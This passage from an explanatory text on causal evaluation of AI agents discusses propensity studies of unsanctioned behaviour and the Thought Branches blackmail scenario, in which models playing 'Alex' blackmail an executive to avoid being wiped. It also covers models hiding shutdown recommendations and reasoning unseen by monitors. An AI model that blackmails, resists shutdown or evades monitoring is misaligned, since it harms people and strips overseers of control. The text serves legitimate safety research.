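Editing text is easy, but it is hard to change only one thing. Deleting a paragraph about a threat also makes the prompt shorter and calmer, and perhaps less like a test. Experimenters therefore need to test many versions of the text and compare the edit they care about with edits that shouldn't affect the agent's behavior.

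### Twelve factors at once

The propensity study by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, discussed earlier for its vague "threat" variable, is the largest experiment of this kind in this field so far. Its 11 environments include a spam filter, a security analyst's desk and an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive. Each gives the model an opportunity for what the researchers call *unsanctioned behaviour*, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. Another language model, GPT-5, read each run and judged whether that specific behaviour had occurred.

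The researchers varied 12 factors:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with the humans' | Instructions to act alone or consult people |
| Whether the AI is under threat | Advice on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
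| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | The date |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

The strategic factors should matter to an agent that weighs means against ends. They come from the theory of *instrumental convergence*, which predicts that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.

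For every run, a program drew the value of each factor independently of the others. This *factorial design* uses runs far more efficiently than changing one factor at a time. With 12 yes-or-no factors and 1,300 runs, for example, changing one at a time requires 13 groups of 100, one for each factor and one with no changes, so each effect comes from comparing 100 runs with 100. If the program instead tosses a fair coin for every factor in every run, each effect comes from comparing about 650 runs with 650. The same runs can be used for all 12 comparisons because the other factors are about equally common in both groups.

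The factors in the study have between two and eight values each, which makes 7,372,800 combinations. The 628,653 runs are spread over 23 models and 11 environments, so nearly all combinations are untested for any given model and environment. A regression fills the gaps by assuming that the factors' effects are additive. Randomisation ensures that the factors vary independently of one another, but their effects could still interact.

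### Why the effects are odds ratios

The effects add up on a logarithmic scale. If p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, its *odds* are p / (1 − p), and the *logistic regression* is

ln(odds) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is the starting level for one model in one environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor. Because these terms are logarithms, adding them multiplies the odds. If the starting rate is 2%, a goal conflict triples the odds and private reasoning multiplies them by 1.5, then the odds become 2/98 × 3 × 1.5 ≈ 0.092, which is a rate of 8.4%.

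Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. The odds roughly double when a rate goes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98%. The scale is reasonable for comparing how sensitive models are, but estimating the damage still requires the percentages, because going from 1% to 2% adds one incident per hundred runs and going from 33% to 50% adds 17.

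Pooling different environments can also change an odds ratio, even when the ratio is the same in each environment and the randomisation is sound. Suppose a threat doubles the odds in two environments, raising the rate from 5% to 9.5% in one and from 50% to 66.7% in the other. The average rate rises from 27.5% to 38.1%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.62. The regression avoids this particular problem by giving every pair of model and environment its own starting level b.

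A more basic reason to measure changes in behaviour instead of rates is that the same rate can have different explanations. A model that resists shutdown in a carefully built scene may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the scene may push models into whatever behaviour its designers had in mind. Removing only the threat from the scene helps to distinguish the two. If a newer model interferes with shutdown scripts less often, it may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may only have learned to leave scripts alone. Varying whether the interference could succeed would help to tell which.

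### Tuning a scene until the model misbehaves

Most models behave well in most scenes. In the first versions of the environments, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, and they rewrote some of them around a dozen times to get any. Rewriting environments in this way is common in research on misbehaving models, and it can produce a spurious effect.

Take a made-up model that doesn't respond to threats but is sensitive to exact wording. One prompt in 20 leads it to misbehave in 40% of runs, and the others in 2%. The researcher starts with a scene that includes a threat and rewrites it until she finds a 40% prompt. Then she deletes the threat. The result is in effect a new prompt, with an expected rate of

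0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

She will probably conclude that the threat caused nearly all of the misbehaviour, but deleting a paragraph about the office car park would have produced the same drop. Järviniemi and colleagues call this error *circular analysis*. Running the two prompts again won't reveal it, because 40% is the true rate for the prompt she found.

To avoid favoring scenes that work especially well when the threat is present, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and kept rewrites that raised the average. This precaution is incomplete because the draws were uneven. Goal conflict and some kind of threat were each present in 75% of runs, so the rewriting had more chances to find wordings that work in those conditions. The researchers acknowledge this and don't think it seriously affects their results.

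Automated tuning can go much further. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model write ethical dilemmas and another score how sharp the conflict was, with rewrites until the score was high enough. Most of the ten models they tested then misbehaved in more than 65% of the dilemmas. The program selected dilemmas for sharpness and not for the tested models' misbehaviour, so this isn't quite the same error. But the 65% figure applies to unusually sharp dilemmas in which half of the available actions were harmful, so an agent choosing at random would have reached the harmful ending as often as the acceptable one.

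### What changed the models' behaviour

The largest effects in the propensity study came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it to avoid misaligned behaviour, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. The researchers also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment. In these regressions, 92% of the clear effects of goals and goal conflicts went in the expected direction, as reported in the section on variables. Whether the misaligned act would work made little difference.

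To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues used Shapley values, treating each group as one player. They measured how much the strategic factors improve the regression's fit when added first and when added last, then divided the average by the improvement from all twelve factors. For example, suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the others alone by 50 and all twelve by 100. Adding the strategic factors last then improves the fit by 100 − 50 = 50 points, so their share is the average of 60 and 50 divided by 100, or 55%. In the actual data, the strategic share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most models. They found no clear trend with capability.

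They say it is unclear what to infer from these shares, and the shares depend heavily on the experiment's design. A factor that hardly varies can't explain much. The instructions contained a goal in 89% of runs and none in 11%, so the goal instruction could explain only about 40% as much variation as it would have with an even split (0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098, compared with 0.25). Another team could choose different factors, or the same ones in different proportions, and get a share of 30% or 70% from models that behave identically. The effects of individual factors are more useful than these shares.

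The date and the tag around the reasoning served as placebos. They should make no difference, and mostly they didn't. One exception was the tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", which appears in several well-known alignment tests. It had a small effect on the most capable group of models, as researchers had suspected it might. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

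The clearest trend was that more capable models responded more strongly to goal conflict. The effect was particularly large for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, largely because of one environment in which an employee asks the AI to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Not sending the email counts as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the employee for clarification first when there was one. This environment accounted for 45% of the unsanctioned behaviour recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The regression correctly showed that goal conflict changed the models' behaviour, but the change here was hardly a step towards escaping human control, since the models were checking with the user before sending a contentious email.

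### What the regression leaves out

The main regression has no *interactions*, meaning cases in which one factor's effect depends on another. For example, a conflict over goals should have a larger effect on a model that has been given a goal, and a promise that nobody can read the model's reasoning should have a larger effect if it has something to hide. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers ran the same settings 30 times each to find out how much of the variation any formula could explain. Even with extra factors specific to each environment, the regression explained only about half of that explainable variation on average, and the 12 factors alone often explained much less. Interactions may account for some of the rest. The reported effects are averages over many combinations of factors, and a particular combination could behave differently.

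Coverage was also uneven. The 11 environments are variations on six scenarios, and four of the six leave at least one strategic factor unvaried because the researchers found it hard to build scenes in which all 12 factors made sense. The spam filter varies neither goal conflict nor threat, and the message-ranking scenes don't vary threat. GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments, a paperwork scene in which it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 678 of 2,248 runs. The researchers note that confusion about the task explains some of these cases. A regression can be used to estimate how sensitive GPT-5 is to threats or goals, but only from that one scene.

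Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the scenes to produce misbehaviour, that some models noticed they were in a test, and that much of the behaviour was mild. They also have no explicit model of what the AI believed or was trying to achieve, so they don't regard the results as direct evidence for or against scheming. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The findings may not apply to later ones such as GPT-6 Astra, especially since the study found few steady trends to extrapolate.

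### Written reasoning as a variable

Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. This reasoning may not explain the action even when it seems to, as when a model writes "my primary goal is survival" and then blackmails someone.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give an example of a sentence that predicts a model's decision but hardly affects it. When a model assessing job applications writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejects the applicant 99% of the time, but the reasoning before that sentence has already settled the answer. To measure a sentence's effect, they draw fresh continuations from just before and just after it and compare the probability of rejection. Some less conspicuous sentences had larger effects. Remarks that an applicant's earlier job was more senior, or that the applicant spoke both English and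 Spanish, pushed the model towards rejection.

Macar and colleagues' main experiment uses a blackmail scene adapted from research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email for a consulting firm. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. They sorted the sentences into types, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan and stating a wish to survive.

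Statements about survival had almost no effect, while planning sentences had a larger one. Macar and colleagues measure effects by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities. For statements about survival, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and blackmail happened half of the time, this would be a change of two to four percentage points. Inserting extra statements about survival also made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

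The threat to Alex may still matter. Deleting "my primary goal is survival" leaves the email about the 5pm wipe in the context, along with the instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In mediation terms, the experiment measures the path from the threat to the blackmail through one type of sentence. The threat may also act through other sentences, or without being mentioned. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the threat itself, and in their environments threats tended to increase unsanctioned behaviour. The two results are compatible if a threat changes what a model does but the model's remarks about survival mostly don't.

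### When a deleted idea comes back

A model often repeats an idea after an analyst deletes it. If the analyst removes "Kyle's affair gives me leverage", the model may write much the same thing three sentences later, so the deletion will seem to have had no effect.

Macar and colleagues therefore use two measures. For the simpler one, they redraw the sentence and keep the runs in which the new sentence means something different. This counts as an intervention because, with the preceding text fixed, the new sentence depends only on that text and the sampler's random draw. Keeping certain sentences is then equivalent to writing them in, for the same reason that observing an action is equivalent to forcing it when the analyst holds the agent's memory fixed.

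The stricter measure, as their formula defines it, keeps only runs in which no similar sentence appears later. This goes beyond changing one sentence, because it selects runs by what happened after the change, which may already reflect the model's decision.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that after the deletion, the model chooses blackmail in 60% of runs and a polite appeal in 40%. After choosing, it mentions its survival in 80% of the blackmail runs and 10% of the others, and the mention doesn't affect what it does. The rate of blackmail was also 60% before the deletion, so the true effect is zero.

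| Which runs the analyst counts | Runs out of 100 | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| All runs after the deletion | 100 | 60% |
| Only runs in which survival never comes up again | 48 | 12 / 48 = 25% |
| All runs, with each later mention redrawn until it says something else | 100 | 60% |

The filter removed most of the runs in which the model had decided on blackmail, because those were the runs that mentioned survival. The drop of more than half in the second row's blackmail rate comes from this selection, not from removing the idea.

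The third row is a real intervention. Whenever the idea returns, the analyst resamples that sentence and keeps the text before it. She never discards a run, so runs in which the model has already chosen blackmail stay in the sample. In effect, she replaces the model with one that never expresses the idea but is otherwise the same. The algorithm that Macar and colleagues use to remove sentences also resumes from where the idea came back, but it goes back to the closest match instead of the first one and gives up after a set number of attempts. The remaining bias depends on how many runs the final filter removes.

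The filter probably doesn't distort the result for survival much. Statements about survival were the easiest type of sentence to get rid of, taking about one to four attempts, so the filter should remove few runs. The insertion experiment, which doesn't select on later events, also showed almost no effect.

The larger effect of planning sentences is harder to trust because it depends on the stricter measure. A model that blackmails Kyle will nearly always write down a plan to do so at some point, so keeping only runs without such a plan comes close to keeping only runs without blackmail. The stricter measure would therefore be high even if the deleted sentence had made no difference. On the simpler measure, which doesn't have this problem, all types of sentence had roughly similar effects.

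### Inserted and resampled sentences

Earlier researchers often tested a model's written reasoning by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences generated by the model. At a chosen point in the chain of thought, they drew many possible next sentences from the model and picked one with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They call such a sentence *on-policy* because the model could plausibly have written it there. Sentences written by people, by other models, or by the same model in another context are *off-policy*.

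Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models ended up blackmailing Kyle or reporting him. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour completely. The researchers also checked how the model responded in the 128 characters after the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail scene: ignored | Blackmail scene: plan changed | Whistleblowing scene: ignored | Whistleblowing scene: plan changed |
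|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scene, a handwritten sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as a resampled one, but it barely affected the outcome. The models seem to have followed the handwritten sentence briefly and then returned to their earlier plan. An analyst who looked only at the next few words would have missed this.

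It is less clear why resampled sentences work better. A sentence the model didn't write may put it in a state unlike anything in its training, as pushing an agent with a memory might. But a sentence the model writes in context is also more likely to mention Kyle, the deadline or a specific alternative than a generic sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", so the comparison changes both the origin of the sentence and its content. An analyst could separate the two effects by having another model paraphrase a resampled sentence, keeping every detail.

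The right method also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Resampling sentences shows what role doubt plays in the model's own reasoning. Someone who plans to steer a model by inserting warnings into its reasoning needs to know the effect of inserted warnings, which was very small here.

### Moving reasoning to another prompt

The same group also tested influences that the model doesn't mention. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

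Macar and colleagues removed the hint but pasted in reasoning the model had produced with it. The effect on the answer is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the reasoning as the mediator. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence contained the error. They describe the reasoning as "nudged" and report that the word "Wait", which these models often use when they start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

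But part of that increase would occur without any hint. The researchers chose texts that ended in B, and reasoning that ends in B tends to lead another copy of the model to B, whatever started it. A fair comparison would use chains of thought that reached B without a hint. If the answers shifted just as gradually in those texts, the slow build-up would not be specific to hints.

### Whether the action follows the decisive line

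Agents often keep structured records of their reasons, memories and constraints, which may or may not influence what they do. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, proposes to test this by changing the one record that should decide the action and checking whether the action changes too. In a made-up example, an agent has to choose between options A and B. If we add to its records that the customer has withdrawn permission, it should refuse both. If we instead add that the customer has moved house, its choice should stay the same.

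The agent answers with one of six codes, including "choose A", "veto" and "defer", so nobody has to interpret its prose. The program fixes the correct code in advance and doesn't show it to the agent. The score is

share of correct actions after a decisive change − share of actions that an irrelevant change altered

The subtraction penalises agents that change their minds at every edit. In 57,816 scored runs built from seven collections of prompts, an agent with all its records scored far higher than one that had no records and chose more randomly. Jia concedes that this isn't a fair contest, because the first agent had more information. The better evidence comes from controls that remove or spoil the information in different ways. Jia ran them on four open models with 20 families of tasks and three ways of organising the agent, which makes 240 combinations:

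| Control | Combinations in which full records did better | Average gain in accuracy from full records |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 238 of 240 | 0.550 |
| Usual mix of actions, chosen without seeing the case | 236 of 240 | 0.593 |
| Records from a different case | 240 of 240 | 0.895 |
| Decisive record partly removed | 193 of 240 | 0.041 |
| Decisive record completely removed (one model) | 60 of 60 | 0.961 |

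The last two rows show that removing only some of the decisive information can mislead. Partial removal lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, which might have suggested that the decisive record hardly matters. Presumably the remaining text still revealed the answer. When Jia removed the decisive information more thoroughly, accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. An analyst can make the same mistake inside a network by removing only one of two components that carry the same information. In text, a second sentence that implies the first is particularly easy to overlook.

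In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max achieved perfect accuracy when given only the decisive record, and 3.3% when given the surrounding description without it. The decisive record contained the code for the correct action, so the models only had to read and repeat it, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Jia acknowledges this and limits the claim to tests of this kind.

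The same experiment raises a doubt about the word "binding". When the models got a record from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. Their actions did depend on the record, but GPT-5.4-mini in particular followed almost any record that looked decisive, even an irrelevant one, which makes it easy to mislead. Jia reduced both rates to 3.3% by adding a small program, separate from the model, that checks whether a record belongs to the current case before accepting the action.

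Jia also tested whether the score predicts success at a more realistic task, finding the file that needs changing for each of 300 bug reports from real software projects. A prediction from ordinary information, such as the length of the report and the model's stated confidence, ranked a random success above a random failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the score raised this to 93.5%. But the score uses several extra runs on each bug report, so some of the improvement may come just from asking the model more often. The six models were also fairly old, and one was GPT-3.5.

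Jia defines "causal" narrowly, as referring to "experimenter-controlled prompt and state interventions". The experiments show that changing a line of text changes the action. They don't show how the model gets from the text to the action, or that the reasons it writes down are the ones it used. The same limits apply to the propensity study and to any other experiment that treats the model as a black box.

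### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Experiments on written reasoning are informative only if the model does its reasoning in writing. Macar and colleagues argue that it often has to, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. To solve a complicated problem, it must therefore write down intermediate conclusions and read them again.

That limit is moving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit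 for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

Deciding to blackmail Kyle probably takes less computation than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model that can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning could also weigh the threat, the affair and the deadline before writing anything. The causal graph would then have a strong arrow directly from the prompt to the action, and deleting sentences from the written reasoning would reveal nothing about that arrow. If deleting some type of sentence had little effect, that would therefore be weak evidence that the corresponding motive is absent.

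An analyst can check how much a decision depends on the model's written reasoning by turning that reasoning off, or cutting it short, and comparing how often the model makes each choice. If the rates stay the same, the model doesn't need the text for that decision, and experiments on individual sentences can't explain it. If the rates change, the text matters, although unwritten reasoning may still contribute. Changing the prompt is informative in either case because it measures the total effect through written and unwritten reasoning.

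## Putting the explanation into words and testing it

A causal model of an agent can have dozens of arrows and hundreds of probabilities. Someone who asks why the agent took a detour wants one or two sentences, so the analyst has to pick out the few causes that answer the question and check that the resulting sentences are true.

### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, calls the event the *fact* and the alternative the *contrast case*. In an example from an earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That answer explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either.

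Miller's definition builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The lava on the direct route explains why the lava agent takes a detour rather than going straight, but not why it goes around on the left rather than the right, because the lava is a reason to go around on either side.

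Miller distinguishes these "rather than" questions from "but" questions, such as why the agent took a detour in one run but went straight in another. The analyst can compare two recorded runs for a "but" question, whereas she has to construct the contrast case for a "rather than" question because it never happened.

The difference cited in an explanation must also be a cause of the agent's choice. When agent A in the T-shaped maze goes left in one run and right in the next, both the pill and the floor have usually changed, but the explanation should cite only the floor because the pill doesn't affect A's choice.

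### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that answers such questions automatically. The main test case is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train a fighting unit or attack. Nine variables describe the game, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and units, and how many enemy units and buildings the agent has destroyed.

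The researchers draw the graph by hand and label every arrow with an action. For example, the arrows from depots and barracks to the number of units are labeled "train", because depots and barracks affect that number only when the agent trains a unit. They call the result an *action influence model*. A program then uses regression on steps recorded during the agent's training to learn a separate equation for each pair of a variable and an action that affects it.

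To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from its immediate result to the reward. Building a depot gives the chain

supply depots → units → destroyed units and buildings

In longer chains, the program keeps only the first and last links, so that the answer contains the immediate result and the goal.

In the paper's worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it builds a depot. A viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The program calculates that barracks would have been the best choice if the agent had three depots instead of one, with all other conditions unchanged. It then fills in a template to answer that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

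The template leaves out the numbers. An explanation such as "It has one depot, and with three it would have built barracks" would have been more informative and easier to test.

The graph also represents how actions change the game, not how the trained network chooses an action. To connect the two, the program assumes that the agent will act on whichever variable is furthest from its predicted value. This rule predicted the agent's next action in StarCraft with up to 94.7% accuracy. In five other environments, the best accuracy ranged from 57% to 86%. These were all predictions of ordinary play, and the paper reports no experiment that gave the agent two more depots to see whether it would build barracks.

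### What the viewers learned

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, divided evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations, and another got simple statements about which variable an action was likely to increase. The other two groups got causal explanations, one more detailed than the other.

The participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

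| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations raised the score by 2.4 points compared with no explanation (interval 0.5 to 4.3, p = 0.006) and by 2.0 points compared with the simple statements (interval 0.1 to 3.8, p = 0.034). If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people without explanations. The detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others.

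Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. The causal ones scored higher than the simple statements for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). The difference for understanding, 0.40, was not significant.

None of the four measures of trust differed significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. A good explanation of a bad agent should lower trust, so higher trust would not have been clear evidence that the explanations worked.

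In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations. Most of these mentioned a future action that depended on the current one, such as training soldiers in order to attack. The original system tended to leave out this middle part of the causal chain. A new version that includes the future action did better than two older kinds of explanation in a study with 90 people.

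### Letting a language model question the simulator

A program with a simulator can construct the contrast case by rerunning the scene. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) does this for recorded traffic. Its program plans a car's next action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a simulated scene without another car's manoeuvre. If the plans differ enough, the program can produce a sentence such as "Red overtaking caused green to slow down". The planner stands in for the real driver, using preferences inferred from a single recorded choice, so the explanation's accuracy depends on how well the planner imitates that driver.

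Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, leave the choice of experiments to a language model. Their system, AXIS, gives it a text description of a driving scene and a user's question. The language model can then send four kinds of request to the simulator:

- "add" puts in another vehicle.
- "remove" takes a vehicle out.
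- "what if" makes a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre.
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After each request, the simulator runs the scene, and the language model drafts an explanation from the results. The model can run up to ten rounds but can stop sooner if it has enough information. It used about five rounds on average.

In one scene, a car moves into the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and brakes. DeepSeek-R1's contrastive explanation cites two experiments as evidence, one in which the other car didn't cut in and one in which the other car was absent. The first car stayed in its lane in both.

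The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions about 10 scenarios, and compared its explanations with those the same models wrote without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, did all the judging, with no human participants. It rated how satisfying the explanations were and how well they matched an expert's account. It also used the explanations to choose the car's goal and next manoeuvre, each from four options.

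Gyevnár and colleagues report relative gains of at least 7.7% in perceived correctness for all five models and at least 23% in goal prediction for four, though the published correctness averages for DeepSeek-R1 (3.73 and 4.00 out of 5) give a gain of about 7.2%. For GPT-4.1, the judge identified the goal in 16 of the 22 cases instead of 13, a 23% gain. For DeepSeek-R1, it identified the goal in 11 cases in both conditions. Predictions of the next manoeuvre improved for two models and got worse for three.

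The comparison also favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers reported the draft with the best combined score for preference and correctness, as rated by the same judge, whereas the models without the simulator got only one attempt. If five drafts were equally good and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score would be about 0.58 points above the average. The reported gains in correctness were between 0.23 and 0.64 points, so selection could account for much of them. The gains in goal prediction are more credible because the researchers did not use it to select drafts, but 22 questions is a very small sample.

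A language model may also make good predictions without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the models were more than 70% accurate when given only the task description and the category names. When the researchers hid the names, the most successful "explanation" simply revealed them. Without any explanation, the AXIS judge identified the car's goal 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An explanation could raise that figure by mentioning where the car is heading, without explaining any of the car's choices.

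### Satisfaction, prediction and intervention

These studies combine different ways of testing an explanation. A *satisfaction test* measures whether people like the explanation, and a *prediction test* measures whether it helps them predict what the agent will do. In an *intervention test*, researchers change something new and check whether the agent responds as the explanation implies.

Satisfaction can be a poor guide to the other two. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation:

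| Explanation | Goals identified (chance: 25%) | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the most influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did barely better than guessing when they used it. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on that description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Ratings and performance can also rise together, as they did in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), so an analyst needs to measure both.

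A prediction test needs a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it, and the difference shows what the explanation added. The result still depends on which situations the test includes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked players to choose the agent's likely plan from a list of eight, but the situations came from ordinary games.

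A causal explanation is a claim about what would happen if something changed, so we cannot test it by asking whether people find it satisfying or by checking whether it correctly predicts unchanged behaviour. In the ordinary T-shaped maze, for example, the explanation "agent A goes to the pill" would probably pass both tests, although agent A follows the floor.

### Testing explanations by editing prompts

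Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built CHIVE, a system that runs intervention tests on language models. One language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, proposes a cause and edits the prompt to test it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. It said a function called with the values 10 and 2 would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The investigating model proposed that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the error.

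Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of answers with the error from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30, a drop of 83 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These further edits test the general claim about names, not just one pair of words.

About 90% of the results held up when another program redid the edits from short descriptions. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, and they treat only the measured results as ground truth. They count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. With 30 answers per version, the margin of error can be as large as 25 points, so some edits in the "no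 effect" group may have a moderate effect.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the results of edits without running them. Three tools that read the target model's internal activations did not improve Claude's predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely mentioned that one caused the other.

### A procedure with held-out interventions

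An intervention is *held out* if nobody used it to find the explanation. The robots that tried out a suggested correction before stacking a cube came close to this kind of test. AXIS could include it by setting aside some simulator requests until the explanation was finished. In general, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Turn the explanation into numerical predictions, including some changes that should make no difference.
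2. Choose held-out interventions, especially ones for which a rival explanation predicts something else.
3. Decide how large an error is acceptable and how many runs to do. With 400 runs, the margin of error on a rate is at most about five percentage points.
4. Run the agent with new seeds and count every run.
5. Accept a prediction if the whole measured interval lies within the acceptable error, and reject it if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise, report the result as undecided.

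With 20 predictions, about one 95% interval will miss the true rate by chance, so a long list needs wider intervals.

Take the explanation that the lava agent makes detours because there is lava on the direct route. The analyst found it by removing the lava, which cut detours from 90% to 20%. She now accepts errors of up to ten points and runs each new intervention 400 times, with these made-up results:

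| Held-out intervention | Predicted detours | Measured detours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the lava to just beside the route | 20% | 24% ± 4 | Accepted |
| Put the lava on a different tile of the route | 90% | 87% ± 3 | Accepted |
| Replace the lava with harmless water | 20% | 71% ± 4 | Rejected |

The agent also avoids water, even though it encountered harmless water in training. Removing the lava could not have shown this, because that left only plain floor. A better explanation might be that the agent avoids anything on its route other than plain floor. The analyst used the water to find this explanation, so she needs new interventions to test it, such as putting a patch of grass on the route.
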